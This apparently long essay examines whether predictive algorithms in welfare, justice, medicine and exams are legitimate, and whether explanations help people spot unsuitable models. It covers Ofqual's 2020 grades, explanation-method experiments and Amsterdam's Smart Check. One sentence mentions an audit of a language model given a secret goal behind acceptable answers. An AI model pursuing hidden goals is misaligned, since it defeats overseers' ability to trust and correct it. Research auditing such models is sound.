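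Predictive optimization had defenders before this critique appeared. Johnson and Zhang compared it with ordinary bureaucratic rules, in which officials choose criteria that seem relevant, rarely test whether they work, and sometimes favour well-organised groups such as veterans. Kleinberg and colleagues argued that some decisions need only a prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella just needs to know whether it will rain, since the umbrella has no effect on the weather. Wang and colleagues answer that officials could test their rules and that simple formulas are often accurate enough, a point Rudin also makes. They found that in every system they studied, unlike the umbrella case, people also had to know what effect the decision would have.

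The defenders are right that a model should be compared with the alternative. Caseworkers also rely on poor proxies and misjudge risks, so a list of a model's flaws doesn't show that it is worse than what it replaced. Wang and colleagues partly accept this, allowing that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including having no system, would cause other serious harm. Their evidence is uneven. They report concrete evidence of six of the seven flaws in COMPAS, but only partial or circumstantial evidence of each flaw in a life insurance tool, a weakness they attribute to secrecy and a lack of research. They studied eight systems chosen for their importance, so the results can't show that every system of this kind has all seven flaws.

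Wang and colleagues conclude that developers and the organisations that use such systems should have to justify them, whereas until now critics have had to prove harm. They would require little justification from a travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday, but much more when the consequences are severe, when the system imposes a burden such as detention, or when people can't go elsewhere. The abstract of their 2023 draft called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate", while the abstract of the version published in 2024 says that it fails on its own terms. The second claim is about whether systems deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency their developers promise. Good enough results could refute that claim, but they would not settle whether a court should detain people for things they haven't done yet.

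Wang and colleagues also propose alternatives that a search for the most accurate model would never produce. A court worried about missed hearings could help defendants get to them. A college could openly admit that nobody can tell which applicants will do best, and hold a lottery among all who meet a minimum standard. All four critics later helped write *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which discusses the gap between predicting an outcome and changing it.

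### Reasons that other citizens could accept

There is a case against leaving these value judgements to experts. Binns argued in 2018 that reasonable people will always disagree about whether an algorithmic system is morally acceptable, and even about whether its outputs count as knowledge. Political philosophers have long faced the same problem with laws, which bind everyone even though citizens differ in religion and moral outlook. One of their answers is public reason, the idea that people who make rules for everyone should justify them with principles that citizens with different values could accept.

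A bank can meet this standard if it refuses a loan because the applicant probably couldn't repay it, but not if it refuses on the grounds that people from her part of town deserve less. But public reason often leaves several options open. The two child welfare agencies can both appeal to children's safety and families' privacy, which nearly everyone values, and still choose different cut-offs. They need a further procedure, such as a vote by elected representatives, to decide between those cut-offs.

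Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that people increasingly use computational systems to govern others, and that such power must be legitimate and held by someone with proper authority. Reasonably competent members of the community must also be able to find out whether it is. The powerful therefore owe explanations to the whole community as well as to the person they refuse. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), Lazar wants them to show what the decision rules are, that the training data are suitable as evidence, that the process is robust, and that it can make the right decisions for the right reasons. Outcomes alone can't establish the last of these. On this account, explaining how a model works is part of justifying its use.

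Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" to mean that the people subject to a power believe it is rightful, which researchers can observe. Good performance doesn't guarantee this belief. Social media companies gave far more people a way to publish their views, but the public still disputed the companies' right to decide who gets heard. Where nobody can explain each decision, Abiri suggests that organisations publish stable principles, write plain letters giving reasons for serious decisions and offer an impartial review. People can accept an unfair system or reject a fair one, so public acceptance can't prove that a system is legitimate in Lazar's sense.

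### England's exam grades in 2020

In 2020 the government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the pandemic. These included A levels, which largely determine university places. Schools submitted the grade they thought each pupil would most likely have got and ranked their pupils in each subject. The government had asked Ofqual, the exams regulator, to keep the national spread of grades close to that of earlier years. The teachers' grades were too generous for that, as they would have put well over a third of A-level entries at A or A*, compared with about a quarter in 2019.

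On results day, 13 August, Ofqual published a report of more than 300 pages on its method. It gave the formula and described how Ofqual had compared several candidate methods by applying them to the 2019 results. (There were no teachers' rankings for 2019, so these tests ranked pupils by their actual exam marks and could not show how well teachers would rank them.) For a large class whose earlier results were all on record, the formula was in essence:

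share of pupils who get a grade = c + (q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade in the subject in recent years. q is the share of this year's pupils expected to get it, based on national data and their earlier exam results, and p is the same figure for the school's previous pupils. Exam boards then handed out the grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. The teachers' own grades counted only in small classes.

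Suppose a physics class has 25 pupils, at a school where nobody has recently got an A* in the subject. If this year's pupils have the same earlier results as their predecessors, q equals p and nobody gets an A*, however good the best pupil is. If they have stronger earlier results and q is four percentage points above p, one pupil gets an A*. So the best pupil's grade depends partly on how well her classmates did in other exams two years before.

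The formula estimated what grades a class would have got if its school had done about as well as usual and national standards had stayed the same. Pupils wanted to know what they themselves would have got, and many thought the grade should reflect their own work. Nearly 40% of A-level grades were lower than the ones teachers had submitted. After days of protest, the government and Ofqual withdrew the calculated grades on 17 August and gave each pupil the teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher. Ofqual's chair apologised for the anguish and the damage to public confidence. He later told a parliamentary committee that neither appeals nor checks for bias could make up for the unfairness pupils felt when, without sitting the exam, they got a grade that they and their teachers didn't believe in.

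Huang and Grote count the grades as a case where the target drifted from the construct, because a school's past results are not the best predictor of one pupil's grade. That is true, but a better predictor would not have removed the conflict. As long as the government insisted on the usual national spread, many pupils had to get lower grades than their teachers had submitted, and no formula could have given them the chance to prove their teachers right.

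The case is good evidence that people can understand a method and still reject the question it answers, but weaker evidence that involving the public earlier would have helped. Ofqual had held a public consultation in the spring, and much of the anger came only when pupils saw their own results. The replacement had drawbacks too, since it rewarded pupils whose teachers had been generous.

### Whether people have a right to an explanation

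Publishing the formula did help pupils in one way, because within days they and their supporters could point to the role of schools' past results and argue against it. In 2022, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defended a moral, rather than legal, right to explanation on similar grounds. She bases it on "informed self-advocacy", people's ability to represent their own interests to institutions that have power over them. A job applicant whom software keeps rejecting needs to know the rules to decide what experience to get next and to argue that she has been treated wrongly.

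Huang and Grote describe two kinds of objection. Taylor (2024) and Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that such a right would demand far more openness than people expect of businesses, public policy or even the best science. Employers often reject applicants without giving a reason, and nobody can directly observe how the manager reached the decision. If the duty to explain fully applied only to users of algorithms, an employer might keep a worse human procedure to avoid it. These critics conclude that the right should be thoroughly revised or dropped.

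The charge of a double standard is fair against anyone who excuses human institutions. Vredenburgh doesn't have to excuse them, because an applicant has the same interest in self-advocacy whether a manager or a model rejects her. There can also be reasons to hold a model to a higher standard. An applicant whom one manager dislikes can try another company, but if many companies buy the same software, she may face the same mistake at all of them.

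The other objection is that explanations wouldn't serve the right's purpose. Taylor argues that they may ignore context or miss the factors that made the difference. Grote and Paulo (2025) add that people need statistical training and knowledge of the field to interpret them correctly, which most people affected by a decision don't have. Huang and Grote compare this situation to science, where most people can't check a result themselves. They hold that the public is entitled to assurance that experts have good enough evidence that a model is reliable.

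Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, would replace the right to an explanation with a right to a justification. They compare it to an appeal in an American court, where the appeal judges ask whether the reasons in the written decision are sound, not what really moved the trial judge. In the same way, a patient placed low in a queue for a kidney needs to hear why that order is fair, given each patient's need and chance of survival. A list of the most important inputs wouldn't tell him that. Babic and colleagues also don't think a majority can settle what is fair, since slavery was wrong however many people supported it.

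This avoids the double standard, because people can ask both humans and machines for good reasons. But explanation still matters, as one of their own examples shows. They imagine a simple, open algorithm that ranks transplant patients sensibly except that it marks down anyone who drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding a system doesn't always make people trust it, but it also shows that people may have to see the rules to learn that the official justification is false.

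### Opaque medical AI

In 2021 the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure used the idea of public reason to argue for a strict requirement that AI be explainable. On this view, people are owed reasons they can examine when a decision affects their health or rights. Maclure accepts that human thinking is opaque too, but argues that courts, appeals and official reviews make up for the failings of individual minds, and that opaque AI has nothing comparable.

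In medicine, though, an opaque model can be reviewed by the same institutions as any other treatment. A new device usually goes through clinical trials and a regulator's review of its safety and effectiveness before patients receive it. Public health systems may then assess whether it is worth the cost, and doctors who use it must follow professional guidelines and answer for negligence. Each step produces reasons that people can inspect and dispute, and none requires anyone to know how the device reaches its results. If these reasons are good enough for lithium, they can be good enough for an opaque model that has passed equally demanding tests. Where the reviews are too weak, the remedy is to strengthen them for all medical products. Explanation methods could still help reviewers. If a tool kept performing well across varied groups of patients but SHAP attributed its advice to strange factors,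 reviewers should investigate further, but they would not have to withdraw the tool.

The argument is most convincing for lower-risk tools and for countries where the reviews actually happen. Some medical software does not go through the full review process, and hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model before outsiders had tested it properly.

It also works best when people agree on what the tool is for. Nearly everyone wants a cancer test to find cancer, but a system that rations treatment has to favour some patients over others, perhaps the sickest or perhaps those likely to benefit most, and a trial can't determine which group should come first. Norman Daniels and James Sabin's widely used standard for rationing requires health authorities to publish their decisions, base them on reasons that the people affected could accept as relevant, and allow appeals, with regulation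 to enforce these conditions. An authority could meet that standard with an opaque model, but it would have to state and defend its choice of which patients to put first.

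## Whether explanations help people notice an unsuitable model

A health authority that publishes how its model ranks patients relies on somebody to object if the ranking is bad, and so do people who want to see inside a model before anyone uses it. This worked in the pneumonia case because doctors saw the asthma rule and recognised the danger. Critics doubt that most people who see an explanation react like those doctors, and researchers have tested this in experiments.

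The conclusions we can draw from such an experiment depend on what kind of problem people had to notice. The model may give a wrong output, such as a price that is far too high. It may base its output on a bad reason, as when an X-ray network uses hospital lettering on the images. Or it may be built to predict the wrong thing, as when a hospital predicts costs to find its sickest patients. This last problem is probably the hardest to notice, because the outputs can be accurate and the reasons can look sensible.

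### Wrong prices for unusual apartments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated what apartments in one New York neighbourhood had sold for, using a model that added up a fixed amount for each input. Some saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. In most of the experiments, the researchers also varied whether the model used two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

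People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-input black box. They would have done better to follow the model's predictions, because it was more accurate than they were.

The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were. The researchers therefore invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced much too high. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the formula corrected this price less than those who couldn't. The same thing happened in the second experiment, which used prices typical of the whole United States.

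In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It came back in the fourth, except among people who also saw a warning in red that the combination of rooms was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself.

These experiments tested whether people notice a wrong output, and in three of the four, a visible formula distracted them and made them worse at it. But the researchers mention that they designed the odd apartment by reading the formula, where they could see at once that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. Rudin's case for readable models depends more on people using a formula this way, to predict where a model will go wrong in general, than on their noticing a single bad price. The participants never had to attempt such a prediction.

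### Bad reasons that nobody has pointed out

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a bad reason. They planted the reason themselves, so they knew the right answer. In one case they trained networks to sort X-rays of children's hands by stage of development, after pasting a hospital tag onto every image of a child who had not reached puberty. To confirm that a network relied on the tag, they added it to images that the network had put in other groups:

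reliance on the tag = share of these images that the network now labels "pre-puberty"

They called a network flawed if this share was above 85% and sound if it was below 10% for every signal they tested.

Saliency maps highlighted the tag when the researchers gave a flawed network an image that contained it. On images without the tag, the maps did not clearly reveal the flaw. An engineer who has never thought about tags may look only at such images and find nothing wrong. The methods were also poor at revealing a network's reliance on a blurred background, even when the researchers were looking for it.

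The maps also tended to raise false alarms, highlighting the tag even when the network was sound and barely relied on it. This weakens the most reliable use of explanations, which is to reject a model after finding a flaw. A doctor who sees a map highlight the lettering on an X-ray has good reason to be suspicious, but should have the lettering removed to see whether the model's diagnosis changes.

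Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants got a warning about possible false signals. Some saw a saliency map. Others saw scores from TCAV, a method that measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, affects the output. A further group saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction, and a control group saw predictions alone. These were the median ratings:

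| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues correctly conclude that without a warning, no method led people to reject the flawed model. But the table shows that saliency maps and TCAV created some doubt, lowering the typical rating from 4 to 3. The training images made people as doubtful about the sound model as about the flawed one, so they didn't help people tell the two apart. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores gave the flawed model a median rating below the midpoint.

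*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, arguing that some explanation methods may be effective even when nobody knows the false signal in advance. It presents a way to compare all types of explanation method on the same task. A method that does well in this comparison may still not help the people who use it.

People can judge a model's reasons separately from its answer when asked to. In *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians*, experts judged a model's diagnoses of five people, some of whom had Alzheimer's disease. In 14% of their responses, they accepted the diagnosis but rejected the reasons. In another 15%, they rejected the diagnosis, although the study included only cases that the model got right. The researchers hadn't planted a flaw, so the study can't show how many of the objections to the reasons were sound.

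Marks's team organised a similar test of a language model, an audit in which the model had a bad reason, its secret goal, for otherwise acceptable answers. But the investigators knew there was something to look for, as did the participants who got a warning.

### Clinicians and biased models

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a randomised study of doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to HealthDay (2023), each participant read nine descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Two cases included no model prediction, to measure how well participants did alone. In others, participants saw predictions from an ordinary model or from one the researchers had deliberately biased. The Hospitalist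 reports that 226 clinicians saw explanations with the predictions and 231 did not.

AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the biased models reduced diagnostic accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. With explanations, accuracy still fell by about nine points, even though they showed the problem. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says the explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

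The clinicians here saw wrong outputs alongside explanations that showed the bad reasons behind them, but most of the harm to their diagnostic accuracy remained. This is stronger evidence against relying on explanations than the apartment experiments, because the participants were professionals making the kind of judgement they make at work. However, the main result was diagnostic accuracy, and a clinician who is swayed by a prediction during a busy shift could still advise the hospital against buying the model after an afternoon spent reviewing it.

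With the ordinary model and its explanations, accuracy rose by more than four points. Some of that benefit came from having a prediction at all, and another experiment separates the effect of predictions from that of explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and saliency maps. The last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 118 people without medical expertise understood counterfactual explanations better than LIME's and also trusted them more, though extra trust is useful only if the model is trustworthy.

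The same problem affects some of the positive results. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers used only cases in which the advice was correct. If an explanation simply makes people more willing to agree with the advice, it will raise their accuracy in an experiment like this and lower it when the advice is wrong.

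None of these experiments tested whether people notice when a model predicts something other than what they need to know. Participants wanted to know an apartment's price, a dog's breed or a patient's diagnosis, and the model predicted just that. The results show that people often miss flaws that an explanation could reveal, but they are only indirect evidence about models like the hospital algorithm that predicted costs.

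### How two correct explanations can disagree

Even an attentive reader can draw the wrong conclusion if the explanation answers a different question from the one the reader has in mind. LIME and SHAP both score a model's inputs, and they can rank them differently for one prediction without either making a mistake. Suppose a bank's model awards points by this invented formula, where balance and income are in thousands of dollars and any balance above 10 counts as 10:

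points = 4 × balance + 0.5 × income

An applicant has $20,000 in her account and earns $50,000. She gets 40 points for her balance and 25 for her income, or 65 in total. The average applicant gets 20 for each, or 40 in total. SHAP attributes 20 points of the 25-point difference to balance and 5 to income. LIME instead uses slightly altered copies of her data. A copy with $19,000 or $21,000 still gets 40 points for balance, so LIME gives balance a weight of zero and only income seems to matter.

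Both accounts are true. SHAP compares her with the average applicant, while LIME describes what small changes would do. Each result also depends on a setting somebody chose. If the bank compared her only with people who have at least $10,000, SHAP would assign her balance a value of zero. If some of LIME's copies of her had $5,000, LIME would give balance a positive weight.

This freedom matters most when the organisation providing the explanation has something to hide. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman describes a talk in which Ulrike von Luxburg argued that a lender in that position can pick a method that is faithful by some definition but still conceals what matters. An applicant cannot easily detect this from the explanation.

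Von Luxburg was also pessimistic about cases where everyone wants a good explanation. SHAP works well for models that add up separate contributions, as the bank's formula does. When inputs interact, a single number for each has to average over different situations, as it did for balance in the earlier loan example. An extended version of SHAP can give separate terms for combinations of inputs and recover the model exactly. But the number of possible terms grows very quickly:

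number of terms for d inputs = 2ᵈ − 1

Ten inputs can produce up to 1,023 terms, and 30 can produce more than a billion. The method is therefore easiest to trust for simple models, which people could often have understood without it.

In *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) observe that explanations are almost never unique and that different methods assume different things about what an explanation is.

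### Why a complete explanation may be too long to read

Better methods might reduce these disagreements, but there is a limit to what any method can do. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved that these four conditions cannot all hold:

- The AI works in a complex environment, where no short program produces the right outputs.
- The AI performs well, so it gives the right outputs a high probability.
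- People can understand the explanation.
- The explanation is completely faithful. Using fixed rules for reading it, a computer could work out the AI's probability for every possible output as precisely as anyone liked.

Understanding has no agreed mathematical definition, so Suzuki and Wang instead require that an explanation be short enough to read, which is necessary for understanding it. They show that a short explanation is impossible if the other three conditions hold.

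The proof relies on a fact about codes. If you know how probable each message is, you can give the likely ones short codes, as Morse code does with common letters. Now suppose that a good AI in a complex environment had a short and completely faithful explanation. You could use it to calculate the AI's probabilities. Since the AI gives the right output a high probability, a short code would be enough to pick that output out. The explanation and the code together would then make a short program for producing the right output, but in a complex environment no such program exists. Leaving out some small terms, the result is:

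−log₂ Q(y | x) + L × |e| ≥ C(y | x)

Q(y | x) is the probability the AI assigns to the right output y given the input x. The first term is roughly the length of the code in bits. |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, L is the largest number of bits needed for a character, and C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that turns x into y.

For example, the shortest program that outputs all of a large collection of answers might be 100 million bits long. If the AI can cut the code to 20 million bits, the explanation must have at least 80 million. At 7 bits a character, that is more than 11 million characters, or about two and a half million words.

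An AI's code and weights are always a complete explanation of it. Suzuki and Wang calculate that even a small language model, with 7 billion weights of 8 bits each, takes up 56 billion bits. A person reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year and need 14 years to finish.

Under the theorem, people can still explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for a particular use, as Suzuki and Wang recommend. They can also replace the model with a simpler one, which may perform worse or just as well. The theorem poses no problem for Rudin's three rules for predicting arrests, because the rules are their own complete explanation. The inequality is a weak constraint for a single yes-or-no decision, because a program that prints "yes" is short. It becomes a strong one when outputs are long or when people consider many decisions together.

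Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that they have not measured how long a nearly faithful explanation must be. Nobody can calculate how complex a real task such as conversation is, either. Programs wrote poor text until developers built very large models, so Suzuki and Wang infer that conversation is very complex. If they are right, nobody can certify a chatbot by reading a complete account of it. Finding a flaw, however, takes only the relevant part of the account.

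### Simplifications and extra checks

*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) defends explanations that are not completely faithful. Fleisher answers objections like Rudin's by arguing that scientists often learn from inaccurate models. The ideal gas law, for example, ignores the forces between molecules, and a well-known model of why vampire bats share food assumes an infinite population of bats that reproduce asexually. Such falsehoods, called idealisations, make a model simple enough to understand and help scientists focus on the pattern they care about. Fleisher thinks LIME does the same when it gives an input a weight of zero, because people can learn from the zero that the input made no important difference in cases close to theirs.

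This is a good answer to the claim that an inaccurate explanation can't produce understanding. If Suzuki and Wang are right about complex tasks, any readable account of a large model has to leave something out. But scientists have tested the gas law and know fairly well when it stops working. An applicant who learns that her balance had a weight of zero may not know that this holds only for small changes. She could spend $15,000 before the bank checks again and lose the loan. Fleisher accepts that explanation methods should meet the same standards of evidence as scientific models. He also concedes that many current uses may not meet them, partly because LIME and SHAP can disagree about which inputs matter most.

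The idealisation argument is also a weak reply to the user experiments. The clinicians in Jabbour's study could see that the biased models were attending to irrelevant things, yet the explanations barely helped. The problem was how the clinicians used that information, so more accurate explanations might not have changed the result.

Biecek and Samek (2024) offer a more practical defence in *Explain to Question not to Justify*. They think researchers have paid too much attention to explanations that reassure customers and patients, and too little to those that help developers find faults. They argue that no single method is enough and that developers should use several, since each shows something different. They also deny that user studies are always the right test, because a tool made for expert radiologists may not help inexperienced medical students, and a developer's debugging tool may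 never reach the public.

The apartment experiments fit this defence well, since lay participants did worse with the formula while the researchers used it to find the model's weakness. Adebayo's results are harder to dismiss this way, because many participants had trained models and their task was the one Biecek and Samek have in mind. Even so, a developer who treats a saliency map as a reason to investigate can follow it with a direct test, such as adding the hospital tag to new images. The test would show whether the flaw was real or a false alarm, provided that something had made the developer suspect the tag. After these experiments, explanations are still defensible as a source of suspicions to test, but not as a safeguard that works because somebody will look at them.

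Neither defence helps with a model that predicts the wrong thing. Even if five explanation methods agreed on how the hospital algorithm predicted costs, a developer would not learn from them that the algorithm was selecting the wrong patients.

### An experiment with the wrong target

To find out whether explanations help with this kind of failure, researchers would need to show people accurate models that predict the wrong thing. They could ask doctors and hospital managers whether to use a model to find the patients with the greatest health needs. Half would assess a model that predicts costs, and half would assess one that predicts how many chronic conditions will flare up. The models would be equally accurate at their own tasks, and everyone would see the test scores.

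The researchers would then divide each half into four groups. One would see only predictions and scores, and another would also get an explanation of how the model uses its inputs. A further group would get no explanation but a single sentence stating the target, such as "This model predicts what each patient's care will cost next year." The last group would get both. Adebayo's training images made people doubt good and bad models alike, so counting rejections of the cost model would not be enough. A better measure is:

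discernment = share who reject the cost model − share who reject the illness model

If seeing how a model works shows people whether to use it, as the first view holds, discernment should rise among people who get an explanation without the sentence. They might notice, for example, how heavily the model relies on past costs. If discernment rises only among people who read the sentence, a hospital would do better to ask suppliers for the model's target than for an account of its weights. People may also need both the explanation and the sentence, as they seemed to need both a warning and TCAV scores to turn against the flawed dog classifier.

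The researchers could add a group that gets a meaningless explanation, to check that people respond to what an explanation contains and not just to its presence. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* has already used this method, showing clinicians explanations in which the contributions of different inputs had been shuffled, without telling them about the shuffling.

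The experiment would be large but feasible. Suppose that 30% of people reject the illness model whatever they see, and that an explanation raises rejections of the cost model from 30% to 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (3 × 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.15² ≈ 306

The eight main groups would then need about 2,450 people, fewer than took part in the apartment experiments. Hospital staff are harder to recruit than members of the public, but fewer would be needed if each assessed several pairs of models for different purposes.

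## Whether discussion before building keeps unsuitable models out

The doctors and managers in that experiment would be judging models that somebody had already built. By then an organisation has spent money on a model, and its staff may be reluctant to consider anything else. Michigan's unemployment agency used a fraud detector called MiDAS for more than two years before realising that over 90% of the tool's fraud findings were false. In *The Situate AI Guidebook*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) trace many such failures to choices that agencies made at the start about which problem to solve and what to predict. They want agencies to discuss those choices before anyone develops a tool.

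Some public bodies already ask their staff to consider whether a model is suitable before building it. The City of San Francisco's *SF AI Playbook* requires employees to confirm first that a problem needs AI. The Center for Public Sector AI's *AI Ready* (2024) is a guide to judging early proposals by their value, feasibility and ethics. The GovAI Coalition's *Community Engagement Handbook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers arguments that staff can use to persuade their managers to consult residents early, such as that it can save money later, which suggests that some managers still need persuading.

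### A guidebook of 132 questions

Kawakami and colleagues designed their guidebook with 32 people: 7 agency managers, 7 developers and analysts, 7 frontline workers and 11 community advocates. Most came from four American public agencies and three advocacy groups. In sessions between November 2022 and June 2023, participants suggested questions that an agency should discuss before it builds a tool, then commented on earlier participants' questions. The resulting list has 132 questions: 52 about goals and intended use, 38 about society and law, 18 about data and modelling, and 24 about how the agency would run and monitor the tool. One question is what problems the tool might cause elsewhere if it did a perfect job of improving its target outcome. This has much the same purpose as the oracle question in Coston's earlier protocol.

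The process has four stages:

1. The agency appoints a facilitator, who chooses topics and invites people. Developers can discuss data and modelling by themselves, but the questions about society and law also need frontline workers and legal experts.
2. The group meets and discusses a selection of the questions. The facilitator notes where people disagree and what nobody can answer yet.
3. The facilitator writes a report with the group's recommendation, the main reasons for it, any remaining tasks, and the main counter-arguments with the group's replies.
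4. The agency publishes the report, holds public meetings, opens an online forum for anonymous comments, and announces what it will do about people's concerns.

The group only makes a recommendation, so the agency still decides. Kawakami and colleagues first wanted to require consensus, but participants thought this was impractical because people in an agency have different values. The agency can therefore go ahead with a tool despite objections, though anyone who reads the report will see them.

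In one developer's account, managers asked for a model that would find fraud where nobody suspected any, and the developer realised that it would refer more cases than staff could investigate. An early meeting might catch such a problem before any model is trained, provided someone asks what would happen to the referrals.

The guidebook is weaker on who gets heard. Its current version is for conversations among an agency's staff, and residents are mostly involved at the last stage. One advocate warned that agencies tend to put off involving the community until "the tool is already created". Even among staff, people with less power may keep quiet. A frontline worker suggested making attendance compulsory, because busy colleagues would otherwise stay away. The same worker suggested letting frontline workers meet separately first so that they could bring their concerns in writing. When Kawakami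 and colleagues published the guidebook, no agency had yet tried it on a real proposal, although the four agencies planned to.

Fourie (2025), in *Deciding How to Respond*, proposes a process for a different decision. A policymaker who learns of an AI system has to decide whether to respond and, if so, whether to use a law, a subsidy, public information or something else. The process divides the discussion into three "spaces". In the coordinative space, participants agree on rules and procedures. In the communicative space, they argue about what the system would mean for society. In the decision space, policymakers end the discussion and are accountable for the result. Each space has its own ordered list of topics and its own outputs.

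Fourie thinks most regulation starts from risk and wants the discussion before building to start from what a system would enable people to do. When the European Commission prepared the EU's AI Act, only one of the six problems it listed was about missing out on benefits. Fourie's framework is a useful correction to any process in which people consider only reasons to reject a system. But the case for it is philosophical, drawing on Immanuel Kant, Isaiah Berlin and Amartya Sen, and doesn't show that policymakers who followed it would make better choices.

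### Two citizens' juries

Two citizens' juries held in England in February 2019, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, are a partial test of the common objection that the public knows too little about the technology to take part in such decisions. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) report that 451 people applied and that the organisers chose 18 for each jury, roughly matching the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. Jurors received £500 for five days. They questioned expert witnesses, some neutral and some arguing for a position, and an independent panel checked the materials for bias.

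The jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to patients, recruiting staff, and a criminal justice case. For each, they voted anonymously for one of three systems. System A was less accurate than a human expert and explained its decisions fully. System B was as accurate as an expert and explained them partly. System C was more accurate than an expert and gave almost no explanation. These were the votes of all 36 jurors:

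| Scenario | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, most jurors thought an accurate answer mattered far more than an explanation of it. One group wrote of the kidney patients, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". Jurors who favoured explanations said people could learn from them and improve their prospects, and staff could use them to find and correct bias. The two juries voted similarly except on recruitment, where 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose System B and Manchester's jurors split evenly.

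The votes show that ordinary people, given time and evidence, can weigh the same trade-off differently in different settings. They don't show whether the public wants these systems, because the ballot had no option to reject them all. A juror who thought courts should not score defendants at all still had to pick one. The organisers also set the accuracy levels to make the choice clear, not to match real systems. Rudin would dispute that the trade-off exists for tables of records, and a juror who agreed with her might have asked for a fourth system that was both readable and accurate. The survey experiments in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* relied on the same assumption, since participants read that a more accurate AI is often less explainable.

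A citizens' panel that began in Belgium in February 2024 had a much broader subject, the future of AI in Europe, according to openresearch.amsterdam, where the city of Amsterdam publishes research. Amsterdam came closer to what Kawakami and colleagues recommend by presenting a particular model to people it might affect.

### Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and sends suspicious applications to investigators. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and visit their homes. They find nothing wrong in more than half of these investigations. In 2019 the city began to design a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It predicted savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the model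 could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

The Dutch government used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by journalists from three newsrooms, describes how Amsterdam tried to avoid a repeat by following almost every recommendation for responsible AI.

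The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a readable model of the same kind Caruana's team built for pneumonia. It used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender and nationality. Developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Anyone who scored above 0.56 would go to an investigator.

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved. The Participation Council did not. This was an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. City staff first presented the plan to it in the autumn of 2021, explaining the inputs and the checks for bias, and two more meetings followed. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. openresearch.amsterdam lists its reasons. It considered some inputs discriminatory, including year of birth. It thought the city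 was using personal data and algorithms without enough openness or democratic control. It also called the plan disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, a city that screened 1,600 applications would process everyone's data to find about 48 cases of fraud. (The model also looked for errors that were not fraud, so it might have found more than that.)

The developers removed age and some other inputs, then carried on. In May 2022 they ran the model on applications from the previous year, and investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. To compare groups, the city used this measure:

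false positive share = people wrongly flagged / everyone in the group

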